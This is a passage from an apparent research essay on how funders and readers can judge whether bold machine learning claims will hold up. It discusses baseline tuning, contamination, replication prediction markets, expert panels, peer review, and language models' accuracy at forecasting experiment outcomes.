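Rerunning the experiment will not expose the problem if some settings really are better than others, because anyone who runs the two published configurations will get the 3.4 points again, no matter how many seeds they use.

Real searches are less tidy than this. Authors often take the baseline's settings from an earlier paper. An inherited setting may be as good as the best of 50 tries if somebody tuned it well, or it may be a poor one that everybody keeps copying, as with AdamW.

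Researchers disagree about how to make comparisons fair. Narang and colleagues recommend keeping settings fixed as far as possible, because a useful improvement shouldn't need special treatment. Wen and colleagues object that even similar methods can need very different settings. The best value of one setting, weight decay, was about 0.6 for an optimiser called Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so a shared value puts at least one of them at a disadvantage. Fixed settings probably favour the established design, since people have spent years finding values that suit it. Narang and colleagues did check whether different settings would help a variant that performed poorly, the Universal Transformer. Of the 25 configurations they tried, only 2 beat their first attempt, and neither matched the standard transformer.

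The right standard depends on the claim. Fixed settings are suitable for testing whether engineers can drop a new part into an existing model. A claim that one method is better than another when each is at its best requires giving both the same search budget.

### What a reader can check in ten minutes

The easiest measure of breadth is the number of benchmarks, and Narang and colleagues' table shows roughly how well a win on one task predicts wins on others. Of the 20 variants that beat the baseline on translation, 17 also beat it on language understanding, compared with 11 of the other 31. On summarisation, 6 of the 20 beat the baseline, compared with 2 of the 31. A win on translation therefore did predict wins on the other tasks, but 14 of the 20 translation winners failed to beat the baseline on summarisation. These results all come from one team's code, with one baseline run per task,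 so the pattern may not hold when outsiders check a claim.

The six variants that won on all four tasks included SwiGLU, RMS normalisation and mixtures of experts, which are now common parts of large language models. This gives some support for using breadth as a signal, but the people who adopted these variants may have been influenced by the study.

Benchmarks also need to differ from one another, because six maths tests give much less evidence than six tests of different skills. Some measures are poor substitutes for what people care about. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the change that lowered scores on the language tests by 16 points raised the error in predicting held-out text by only 2.4%. A paper that reported only that error would have made the change look nearly harmless.

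Readers can judge the tuning by checking whether the paper lists the settings tried for each method. If it lists them for the new method but not for the baseline, the worked example is a fair guide to what may have happened. Readers can also look up the baseline's score in another paper, which takes only a minute and is how Chandak and colleagues found most of their discrepancies. A 15-point gap between the two scores may have an innocent explanation, such as a different prompt, but the authors should be able to give it. Several studies have measured how much poor tuning distorts a comparison. Limozin and colleagues, for example, found that one paper's choice of settings had lowered its baseline's score by 5.5 points. Nobody seems to have measured whether papers that report equal tuning budgets hold up more often, so only argument supports this signal so far.

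The largest scale tested has a little more evidence behind it as a signal. Zhao and colleagues took eight changes that had scored above the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters and tested them at 3 billion. Seven still scored above it and one broke down. Of four changes that had scored below the baseline, two still did and two broke down. The small-scale results predicted well whether a change would help, but poorly which would help most. The seven successes are not independent, because Zhao and colleagues compared them all with the same run of the larger baseline. If that run scored unusually low, all seven changes would look better than they were. The increase in size was also small, and MiniMax's experience suggests that a larger one can reveal weaknesses that don't appear in small models. Readers should therefore compare the largest model tested with the size at which anyone would use the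 method.

A comparison run by someone other than a paper's authors is probably the strongest of these signals, judging by how poorly authors' own comparisons held up in the re-evaluations. But the table above shows only that outsiders are stricter. Estimating a likelihood ratio would require a set of claims for which a second outside comparison later checked the first.

Outsiders are also surprisingly hard to find. Matteo Pagliardini helped to invent AdEMAMix and was one of three people who wrote the benchmark that ranked it first. Such ties need not matter much. Three of Wen's collaborators had helped to invent Sophia, an optimiser with a claimed twofold speed-up, and the group's benchmark did not support that claim.

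A private test set guards against two kinds of contamination. The test questions may have been in the training data, or the authors may have tried many versions and kept whichever scored best on the test. Hochlehnert and colleagues found signs of one or the other in results on AIME, an American maths contest with 30 problems a year. Reinforcement learning with the LIMR recipe raised one Qwen model's score on the 2024 contest from 21% to 31%. On the 2025 contest, held after the model's release, the same training took the score from 9% to 8%. The harder problems in 2025 can't fully explain this, because a model trained on worked solutions gained almost 19 points on the 2025 contest and 18 on the 2024 one.

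New questions can therefore expose a false gain, as a private test set would. No one seems to have measured whether claims tested on private sets hold up more often. A private set also doesn't fix a weak baseline. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model kept most of its score on ARC Prize's private tasks, but the claim about its hierarchy still failed.

### Narrow tests of good ideas

Defenders of new architectures reply that breakthroughs also look narrow at first. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer tested it mainly on translation, and a reader who insisted on breadth would have dismissed it. Broad testing costs money, so a paper's scope may reflect the research budget more than the quality of the idea.

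Some of the failures above could turn out this way. Zhao and colleagues found that hyper-connections, which give a network several parallel channels between layers, lowered scores at 1.2 billion parameters and broke down at 3 billion. But they could build only part of the method in their code, so the full version might have done better. After a disappointing earlier experience with attention methods that use less computation, MiniMax put a new sparse design into its later M3 model. It reported that the design matched standard attention on the vast majority of capabilities, with a twentieth of the previous model's computation per token on very long texts. A funder who had rejected the whole approach because of the company's earlier experience would have been too hasty.

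As the reply says, a narrow test leaves a claim unverified, not falsified, but that doesn't make the claim likely. The re-evaluations mostly tested methods that had won their authors' own tests, and only around one in ten kept a clear advantage on wider ones. Most ideas that look narrow at first are narrow, and the transformer is famous because it was an exception.

How much narrow testing should count against a claim also depends on who makes the claim. A university group that tests a new design at 100 million parameters may have had no way to test it at a larger scale. A company with thousands of processors could have run the larger comparison, so if it publishes only the small one, a reader may reasonably suspect that it ran the larger one and got bad results.

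## The case for asking informed people: forecasts, markets and peer review

A paper seldom reveals that its authors put too little effort into the baseline, but someone who works with that baseline every week may know. Such knowledge often stays unpublished. The 2025 *Position* paper proposing a track for refutations describes a researcher who found that a new optimiser had only beaten a badly tuned baseline. The researcher posted this on Twitter but never wrote a paper about it, believing the field would not value one.

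A funder could therefore ask people who know the area how likely a claim is to hold up. Social scientists have tested this approach several times, and groups of informed people correctly predicted the outcomes of about three in four replications. Hardly any comparable tests exist in machine learning.

### How a replication market works

In a replication market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if a later study replicates a finding and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract trades at 60 cents, the traders collectively give the finding about a 60% chance of replicating.

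*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) describes forecasts for 28 classic psychology experiments that a team at the University of Hong Kong planned to repeat. Participants, who could not be members of the replication team, first filled in a survey giving the probability that each study would replicate. They then had two weeks to trade in a prediction market with $50 each in credit, and their final payment depended on the replication results. For each study, they could read the original article, the registered plan for the replication and a short summary. They also knew that each replication would have at least a 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

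Only about 50 people traded on each study, so a trader might wait a long time for somebody to take the other side of a bet. Earlier markets solved this with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade at a price set by a formula. Under the usual formula, the logarithmic market scoring rule, a trader who moves the price from p to q gains

b × ln(q / p) if the finding replicates, or

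b × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p)) if it does not,

where b is a constant that the organisers choose. Suppose that b is 100 tokens, the price is 50%, and a trader thinks the true chance is 80%. If she pushes the price up to 80%, she gains 47 tokens if the finding replicates and loses 92 if it doesn't. By her own estimate, that is worth 19 tokens on average. Stopping at 70% would be worth 17 tokens, and pushing on to 90% would be worth 15. She therefore does best by moving the price to her honest estimate, provided that she has enough tokens and cares only about her average winnings. The price when the market closes is the forecast.

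That price is a forecast of whether the replication will succeed, and *Replication Markets* (2020) cautions that a single replication is only a proxy for the truth. Suppose a replication has a 90% chance of detecting a real effect and a 2.5% chance of succeeding by luck when there is none. A finding that everybody knows to be real should then trade at 90%, and a price of 60% implies a 66% chance that the effect is real.

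### How an expert panel works

The main alternative to a market is a structured discussion. The University of Melbourne's *repliCATS* project uses a procedure called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each member of a group studies the claim and gives a probability, then revises it after the group discusses its reasons. A formula combines the revised estimates into one forecast. According to *repliCATS-SCORE*, the project collected judgements and written reasons for 4,000 claims. The reasons may be as useful to a funder as the forecast, because they can help identify the experiment that would settle whether the claim is true.

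The formula used to combine forecasts affects their accuracy. A plain average tends to land near the middle, even when several people have independent reasons for leaning the same way. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) compared several formulas on survey answers about 103 findings. With outcomes scored 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the plain average had a mean error of 0.42. The share of people who thought success more likely than not had an error of 0.39, and market prices had an error of 0.38.

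These differences may be partly due to the measure, absolute error, which rewards exaggeration, unlike the Brier score. Someone who believes that a finding has a 70% chance of holding up can expect an absolute error of 0.42 if she says 70%, but only 0.30 if she says 100%. Market prices and vote counts were both more extreme than the average survey answer, so the measure may have favored them.

### The record in social science

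Gordon and colleagues pooled four tests of these methods. Dreber and colleagues (2015) ran markets on psychology findings, and Forsell and colleagues (2019) did the same for the second Many Labs project. Camerer and colleagues ran the other two tests, on economics experiments (2016) and on social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science* (2018). In the table, a market price of 50% or more counts as a prediction that the finding would replicate.

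| Markets | Findings | Replicated | Correct predictions | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreber and colleagues (2015) | 40 | 38% | 70% | 56% |
| Camerer and colleagues (2016) | 18 | 61% | 61% | 75% |
| Forsell and colleagues (2019) | 24 | 46% | 75% | 64% |
| Camerer and colleagues (2018) | 21 | 62% | 86% | 63% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 73% | 63% |

The economics result is no better than always betting on success, which would also have scored 61%. In social psychology, where Replication Index puts the replication rate at about 25%, always betting on failure would be right about 75% of the time.

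Traders were too optimistic in all four projects, by 14 points overall. Chandrashekar and colleagues found almost the same bias, with prices averaging 70% when 57% of the studies replicated. Their prices also correlated less strongly with the outcomes than in the earlier projects (0.43 compared with 0.58), but they had 28 studies, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.69.

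SCORE provided the largest test. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts for 3,000 papers by both the repliCATS panels and a separate team, Replication Markets, which used surveys and trading. About half the papers that SCORE tried to replicate passed, according to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, so blind guessing would have been right about half the time.

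Mody and colleagues checked the forecasts against 37 independent replications. Both methods had a typical AUC of 0.76. Replication Markets was typically right 73% of the time and repliCATS 68%. Depending on how the researchers combined the individual judgements, accuracy ranged from 68% to 76% for Replication Markets and from 59% to 78% for repliCATS. The Center for Open Science quotes the best figures, 76% and 78%, but appears to have swapped the two teams.

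The typical figures are the safer guide, because repliCATS tested 38 formulas for combining judgements, and the best of them will look good partly by luck. With 37 papers, 76% and 78% differ by one paper, and even the 73% has a standard error of about 7 points. Zimmer (2026) reports in *The New York Times* that SCORE's experts were right about three-quarters of the time on 132 replications, which suggests that the 37-paper sample was not badly misleading.

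A funder mostly wants to know which claims to test, and one experiment used a market to help decide that. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues had 162 social scientists trade on 41 online experiments. The prices helped decide which ones the team would repeat. The Center for Open Science's *Decision markets predict replicability of online experiments* reports that 83% of the 12 highest-priced studies replicated, compared with 33% of the lowest-priced. If the lowest-priced group also had 12 studies, a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.04). However, comparing only the extremes makes any forecaster look better, because it leaves out the claims the traders were unsure about.

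These forecasts were cheap. Chandrashekar and colleagues gave $50 to each of 114 market participants across two rounds, or about $200 per claim. *Help forecast study replication in this social science*, an invitation to join Replication Markets, advertised just over $100,000 in prizes for 3,000 claims, or about $33 each. Neither figure includes the organisers' time or the replications themselves. In the pooled markets, 65% of the eventual reduction in error came in the first hour. One trader who finished first in six of the ten Replication Markets rounds skimmed 2,578 papers in a year, at about two and a half minutes each.

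### Whether forecasters know more than the p-value

A forecaster who spends two and a half minutes on a paper is probably looking at its statistics. If that is all forecasters do, a funder could skip the market and read the p-value. Gordon and colleagues' data allow a rough test of this. In their data, 74% of findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the others. The last row of this table gives the counts those percentages imply.

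| Forecast | Predicted to replicate | Of these, replicated | Predicted to fail | Of these, replicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market price of 50% or more | 72 | 47 | 31 | 3 |
| Average survey answer of 50% or more | 81 | 48 | 22 | 2 |
| Original p-value of 0.005 or less | 46 | 34 | 57 | 16 |

(The paper's text gives 73 for the first cell, one too many for 103 findings.)

The markets and the p-value rule were each right about 75 findings, so two weeks of trading by paid academics produced no more correct answers than a rule that takes seconds to apply. Similarly, the random forest that Altmejd and colleagues trained mostly on statistics such as p-values had an AUC close to that of SCORE's experts.

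But the markets and the rule made different mistakes. Findings priced below 50% almost always failed, and a low price was stronger evidence of failure than a weak p-value (a likelihood ratio of about 0.11, compared with 0.41). A high price was weaker evidence of success than a strong p-value (2.0, compared with 3.0). If these ratios applied to bold claims with a 25% chance of holding up, a low price would cut that chance to 4% and a weak p-value to 12%. A high price would raise it to 40% and a strong p-value to 50%.

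So traders seem to know something beyond the p-value, at least about which findings will fail. They may find some hypotheses implausible, or know that a type of experiment has failed before. But part of the difference comes from the 50% cut-off, because traders were optimistic and priced only findings they seriously doubted below it. The exact prices also correlated more strongly with the outcomes (0.58) than the p-value rule did (0.46), but a price can take many values and the rule has only two. Gordon and colleagues have published their data, so someone could test whether prices still predict replication among findings with similar p-values. The SCORE results are a further hint that people add something, because none of its three automated methods was consistently effective.

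If forecasters succeed mainly by reading p-values, much of their skill won't carry over to machine learning, where most papers don't report any. An ability to recognise implausible claims might carry over, and machine learning researchers may know even more than psychologists do, because they can often try a new method within days and they hear from colleagues who tried it and gave up.

### Forecasts and bets on machine learning

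In the closest thing to a scored test of expert forecasts in machine learning, the experts did no better than chance. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) asked 25 experts in language processing to predict which of two ideas from their field would score better on a set of benchmarks. Five experts worked on each of 45 pairs, spending more than 45 minutes on it between them. Their combined answer was right for 22 pairs, or 49%.

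With 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 64%, so bad luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap from the 73% in social science. But the researchers deliberately chose a hard subset of pairs. The task also differs from judging a bold claim, because both ideas in a pair may be sound and the difference between them may be small. Predicting whether a new architecture will beat a well-tuned transformer might be easier, since the experts could rely on the fact that most don't.

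Experts may know when to trust their own predictions. In *SciPredict* (2026), specialists in the natural sciences predicted the outcomes of experiments in their own subfields and were right only about 20% of the time. But their accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they rated least feasible to predict to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. If machine learning experts are similar, a funder should ask them how predictable a result is as well as what they expect, and ignore the guesses of those who say they can't tell.

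Jonathan Frankle, then a professor at Harvard, made a well-known bet with Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech that on 1 January 2027 a "Transformer-like" model will hold the best results on most benchmarked tasks in language processing. The bet is still open, and *Is attention all you need?*, a page on the play-money betting site Manifold, reproduces the proposition.

On the CS224U podcast's *Podcast episode* (2022), Rush said he had been impressed by S4, a state space model that offers an alternative to the transformer. He wanted to bet on a small laboratory inventing something radically new, though he expected to lose. He argued that training a very large model takes years of planning, so companies won't risk a major design change even if a better design exists. Chip makers may then build hardware around the transformer, which would make it even harder to replace.

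Forecasters on two sites have given very different odds on nearly the same question. A Metaculus question (2024) on whether transformers will lead most language-processing benchmarks on 1 January 2027 stood at 98% in November 2025, with 19 forecasters. Manifold's version stood at 64% in April 2026. Doubts about the wording may explain much of the gap. Manifold users asked whether a hybrid such as Jamba would count, and one reported Rush's view that a model made of several transformer "experts" would still be a transformer. In December 2025, traders gave 97% odds in a separate Manifold market, *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, where modified transformers and near-ties counted as "yes".

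The definition of "transformer-like" has become more important since 2022. Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists several recent model families, including Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, that combine transformer attention with recurrent layers, which process text in order and keep a running summary. If a hybrid model led most benchmarks on 1 January, Rush and Frankle would have to decide whether it was transformer-like before they could settle their bet.

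A funder would learn little about forecasting in general even from a clear result. If transformers win, a forecast of 98% will have a Brier score of 0.0004 and a forecast of 64% will have a score of 0.13, but one outcome isn't enough to judge which group is better calibrated. Distinguishing forecasters who are right 70% of the time from coin tosses takes nearly 50 scored claims, even if one accepts a 20% risk of missing the difference.

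The wager also concerns whether a design is adopted more than whether it is better. A new design could be better than the transformer and still lose the bet because no company trains it at full scale, which is the outcome Rush feared. Another Manifold market, *Will a lab train a >=1e26 FLOP state space model*, was directly about adoption, and its 32 traders put the chance of this happening by the end of 2025 at 25%. Other predictions are too vague to score. Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, betting that somebody will find an architecture as big an improvement on the transformer as the transformer was on the LSTM, but the quotation includes no date or test.

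A useful market on a bold claim would have to specify the test that settles it. For the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, one contract could have paid out if the model scored at least 30% on ARC Prize's private tasks, and another if it beat an ordinary transformer of the same size by at least 10 points. Only the first would have paid out. Somebody must also pay for the test, and fully rerunning a leading paper's experiments can cost thousands of dollars. Holzmeister and colleagues' design reduces that cost because traders forecast every claim but the organisers test only some of them.

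### Peer review, awards and citations

Most people in machine learning already rely on a panel of experts when they treat acceptance at a leading conference as evidence that a paper is sound. Reviewers read the paper closely and often know the area, so acceptance amounts to a forecast that others can use with no extra work.

Peer review is a noisy signal, though reviewers agree more than they would by chance. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees, 166 papers the first time and 882 the second. Both times, the committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of the papers, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. If the committees had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, each would have rejected about three-quarters of the other's choices.

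These experiments measured agreement, not whether the accepted claims held up. Reviewers also judge novelty and interest, so two committees could disagree about a paper that both consider correct. The *Position* paper argues that reviewers rarely have time to find deep flaws, since they have only a few weeks and proving a flaw usually takes much longer. NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, about ten times as many as a decade earlier, and the number of qualified reviewers has not kept up.

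Awards might be more informative because more senior people look at the candidates, though the *Position* paper lists several prize-winning or highlighted papers that other researchers later contested. An Outstanding Paper at ICML 2022 claimed that training on a condensed version of a dataset protects the privacy of the people in it. Carlini and colleagues replied that the method was no more private than a naive baseline and that a standard technique outperformed it. They also argued that one assumption in the paper's proof was stronger than the result the proof was meant to establish.

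Other cases are less clear. The critic of an ICML 2023 Outstanding Paper argued that its core contribution was eight years old, which challenges its novelty but leaves open whether the method works. Researchers claimed in a *Nature* paper and two NeurIPS spotlights that networks trained to track their position spontaneously develop patterns like those in mammals' brains. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the researchers' design choices had put the patterns there. Schaeffer is also the lead author of the *Position* paper, so the list partly reflects disputes in which he took a side.

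In 2026, SAI reproduced under a third of the claims in the median ICML oral, so being chosen for a talk was no guarantee that a paper's claims would hold up that year either.

Citation counts are probably a misleading sign of truth, at least in social science. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) compared papers that had replicated with papers that had not, using the same large projects in psychology, economics, and *Nature* and *Science* that the early markets covered. Papers that failed to replicate had been cited more often, and the gap did not close after the failures became public, when only 12% of citations mentioned the failed replication. Surprising results are probably more likely both to attract attention and to be wrong. Chandrashekar and colleagues' 28 classic studies had a median of 1,039 citations, and 57% of them replicated, not far from the 49% in SCORE's broader sample.

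Machine learning also has heavily cited results that are in doubt. Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for representing documents as lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results could not be reproduced. Citations may still be more informative in machine learning than in psychology, because many come from people who ran the method. Readers can check whether the citing papers used the method successfully or only mentioned it.

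Reviews may be more useful than the decision they lead to. ICLR also allows anyone to comment publicly on submissions. The *Position* paper describes an ICLR 2025 submission that Schaeffer accused of suppressing contrary evidence. The area chair, who oversees the reviewers, rejected it but was overruled, and the paper became a spotlight. A funder who checked only its status would have counted that in its favour, but ten minutes reading the comments would have turned up a specific objection to investigate.

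## The case for asking models to predict the result

Researchers published more than 10 million papers in 2024, up from just under 4 million in 2000, according to the Center for Open Science, and the pool of reviewers has not kept pace. Experts could not forecast every claim, but models could read every paper. On social science findings, the best models seem to predict about as well as the p-value alone. They look more promising on machine learning experiments, but nobody seems to have tested whether they can tell which published machine learning claims will hold up.

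### Scoring published findings

Yang, Youyou and Uzzi made the best-known early attempt to predict replication with a model in *Estimating the deep replicability of scientific findings using human and artificial intelligence* (2020). Their program used a paper's prose, not its statistics. It represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways, and combined these into one list for the whole paper. It was then trained on past replication projects to predict from a paper's list whether its findings would replicate. They reported accuracy of 65% to 78% on studies outside the training data, about as good as prediction markets.

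In 2023 the same group trained a model on 388 replicated papers and used it to score more than 14,000 psychology papers. Kapoor and Narayanan objected in *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* (AI Snake Oil) that 388 papers is a very small sample, and that the 14,000 came from quite different journals and subfields. The training papers were mostly from prestigious journals, and someone had thought each one important enough to replicate. Such a model can lose much of its accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of paper, and hardly any of the 14,000 had replication results, so a drop would be hard to detect. The developers had checked that a model trained on one subfield worked on another, but only within the 388.

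Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, found that the training data for a model of replicability in psychology contained duplicates, which can cause leakage, and that the model's predictions tracked writing style, which does not cause a finding to replicate. *A metric of knowledge as information compression reflects reproducibility predictions* reports that deep learning was 68% accurate when it used only the original article. Gordon and colleagues' p-value rule was right 73% of the time on a different set of findings.

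A fairer test uses claims whose replication results are still secret. SCORE's three automated methods had been inconsistent, and in 2025 the Center for Open Science invited anyone to predict replication results, offering cash prizes. For each claim, teams received details of the paper, the text of the result and, where available, its effect size and p-value. They then estimated the probability that the finding would replicate.

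The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) reports that all ten teams in the first round scored worse than the 0.25 earned by predicting 50% every time, even though they had hundreds of earlier replication outcomes for training. They did beat random numbers, which would score about 0.33 on average. The organisers then added the first round's outcomes to the training data, and every team beat 0.25 in the second round. Only about half did in the third, according to the Center for Open Science.

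| Round | Claims scored | Share that replicated | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replicated among the highest-rated fifth | Replicated among the lowest-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 points more than the lowest fifth | – |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

The Brier score has three parts, which help explain these results:

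Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty, the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, measures how hard the set of claims is to predict. It was almost the same in all three rounds (0.247 to 0.249). Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate claims that replicate from claims that don't. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual rates. With no calibration error, claims given a 40% chance of replicating would replicate 40% of the time.

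Suppose two forecasters sort claims into the same two equal-sized groups, and 78% of one group and 33% of the other replicate, as in round 2. If one forecaster predicts 78% for the first group and 33% for the second, their Brier score is 0.196. If the other predicts 100% and 0%, their score is 0.275, which is worse than predicting 50% every time. The two forecasters have the same resolution and differ only in calibration.

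A funder who wants a ranked list needs resolution, since anyone with outcomes from similar claims can correct the calibration afterwards. The round 1 models had almost no resolution. In round 3, resolution fell a little, but calibration probably fell more. The round 3 claims came from a different project, on health behaviour, and replicated less often than those in the teams' training data, so the highest forecasts were much too high. Calibration would be even worse on bold machine learning claims. If only a quarter of them hold up, a program whose forecasts average about 50% will be far too optimistic.

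Round 3 is also a small sample. A fifth of 41 claims is about eight, so the 61% and 29% depend on a few claims that many teams rated similarly. In each round, the organisers compared only each team's best set of predictions, chosen with hindsight, which makes the teams' results look somewhat better than they were.

The Center for Open Science would consider automated prediction a viable answer to the shortage of reviewers only if models consistently scored below 0.20. A perfectly calibrated model that matched the round 2 separation but could not rank the claims in the middle would score about 0.23.

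It is unclear whether the programs add anything to the statistics in their input. In round 2, a rating in the top fifth had a likelihood ratio of about 2.9, and a rating in the bottom fifth about 0.40. In Gordon and colleagues' data, a p-value of 0.005 or less had a ratio of 3.0, and a higher one 0.41. This comparison is rough because the claims were different. But the p-value rule sorts every claim, while the programs' figures cover only the 40% they were most confident about. In round 3, the programs' ratios were weaker, at 1.8 and 0.48.

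### Predicting machine learning experiments

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, the study in which 25 experts did no better than chance, tested language models on the same task on a much larger scale. Its test set has 1,585 pairs of ideas, each pair taken from a single conference paper. The winner is the idea that did better on more of that paper's benchmarks.

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, was right on 51.9% of pairs, even with help from a program that searched for related papers. The researchers then fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on this one task. After training on 6,000 older pairs to answer directly, it was right on 77%. Versions trained to write out their reasoning first were right on only 48%, so a funder who used the better version would get a prediction without an explanation.

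The researchers asked about each pair of ideas twice, swapping their order, and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the right idea both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that guessed but picked the same idea both times would score 50%.

On the 45 pairs that the experts also judged, the fine-tuned system got 29 right and the experts got 22. If the two sets of answers were independent, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. Another test used 33 unpublished ideas, half from an AI system and half from human researchers, who needed about 103 hours to implement each one. The model predicted whether each idea would beat its baseline and was right on 21 of them (64%). With so few ideas, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 47% to 78%. The paper doesn't report how many of the ideas won, so always predicting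 that the baseline would win might have been just as accurate.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) reached almost the same figure with a far smaller model in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score. Under the same strict scoring, an open model with 8 billion parameters rose from 20% to 77.1% after fine-tuning, while GPT-5 reached 61.1% without fine-tuning.

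But the test ideas came from the same years as the training ideas, and all concerned language processing. On 705 newer pairs from other areas, such as speech synthesis, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell to 45.7%, level with GPT-5's 46.0%. The best of several variants reached 49.1%. If the fine-tuned model answered consistently on at least 85% of these pairs, as it had on the original ones, no more than 54% of its consistent answers were right, which is hardly better than chance. The new set was probably harder, though, because it included near-ties, which the original set left out.

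A claim is bold because of the size of the win, which predicting the winner doesn't reveal. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could predict the score itself. They had AI models propose 288 changes to working solutions for eight past competitions on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning contests. Half the changes were meant to raise the score, and half were plausible ideas that the proposer expected to lower it. The team ran each change once, then asked five leading models to predict the new score from the idea and the altered code.

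Claude Opus 5.5 made the best predictions, with an R² of 0.49, meaning that they shared about half their variation with the actual changes. The open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 had R² values of 0.18 and 0.13. Opus also got the direction right for 82% of the ideas, while always predicting no improvement would have been right for about 57%. Under a simple statistical model, running only the idea Opus ranked highest in a large set would give about 70% of the gain from the best idea.

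A funder should trim these models' predictions rather than inflate them, even though Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. For example, when a change was worth two standard deviations, Opus predicted about 1.2. Any sensible forecaster who is unsure will do this, because an unusually large result usually includes some luck. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the slope of predicted changes against actual ones equals R², and all five models had slopes above that. Opus had a slope of 0.61 and an R² of 0.49, which implies that when it predicted a gain of one standard deviation, the actual gain averaged about 0.8 (0.49 / 0.61).

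*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides a tougher naive comparison. In this benchmark, AI models or human experts direct a series of experiments on a research problem while a separate AI agent writes the code. For 1,173 of those experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn asked other models to predict the score from the experiment's description and the earlier results in the series. They divided each prediction error by the typical change in score from one experiment to the next.

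Guessing that the next score will match the last one gives an error of 0.608, and guessing that it will match the best so far gives 0.561. Even a perfect predictor would have an error of at least 0.211, because identical experiments give slightly different scores. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that models have closed half the gap between the last-score guess and this minimum, which implies an error of about 0.41. At the current rate, models would close 90% of the gap by late 2030.

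In TasteVal's better-known result, Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts with less than half their computing time. That result measures skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, not forecasting. The same transcripts show that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed, a weakness that matters for judging claims. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much scores varied from run to run and dismissed gains smaller than that variation.

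### Judging the plan

A model could also judge whether a study's design can support its claim. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 1,099 ICLR submissions from 2022 to 2026, removed the results, and asked 12 models whether each research plan was sound. They based the correct answers on reviewers' soundness scores, excluding papers with middling scores or much disagreement among reviewers.

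With an ordinary prompt, the models approved on average 92% of the sound plans and 74% of the unsound ones. If approval were as informative about bold claims, it would raise the chance that a claim holds up from 25% to only 29%. When the prompt told them to reject any plan that wasn't clearly strong, they approved 36% of the sound plans and 20% of the unsound ones. The most accurate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right about 71% of the time, while always approving would have been right 58% of the time.

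Because the reviewers had seen the results and the models hadn't, Ho and colleagues also asked 12 researchers to judge 327 of the plans without results. The models still approved 65% of the plans these researchers judged unsound. The models do notice glaring problems. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1% when Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between the hypothesis and the experiments into 100 sound plans. It was much less sensitive to subtler flaws, and a poorly tuned baseline is usually a subtle flaw.

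Models are no better at matching experts' preferences. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score AI-written research proposals, then discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise the scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident that one proposal was clearly better. Other researchers' scores agreed with those choices 77% of the time. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed only 53% of the time, so the 77% applies to the clearest cases.

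The 19 models scored from 41% to 60% on 92 pairs, where guessing would score 50% on average. The top score, by Claude Fable 5, could be luck, because if all 19 models had been guessing, the best score would have been about 60% on average. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, which is some evidence of skill, but that comparison uses the same 92 pairs.

### Remembered results

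A model that has read a paper's results can recall them instead of predicting them, so these accuracy figures mean little unless the experiment is newer than the model's training data. Researchers have handled this with varying care. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* used only pairs with at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, in June 2024, and allowed its search program to retrieve only older papers. TasteVal's tasks are private. Ho and colleagues repeated their test with ICLR 2026 papers and models whose training data ended before those papers appeared, and the models approved nearly the same share of unsound plans (77% compared with 74%).

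The other results are harder to trust. Bansal and colleagues used old Kaggle competitions with public leaderboards, and the models' training data may well have described what worked in them. That might partly explain why Opus's R² was 0.94 on one competition and 0.39 on another. GPT-5, which was not fine-tuned on Mule and colleagues' data, fell from 61% to 46% on their newer pairs. Memorized results from some of the older leaderboards could also explain this drop, though the newer pairs were probably harder too.

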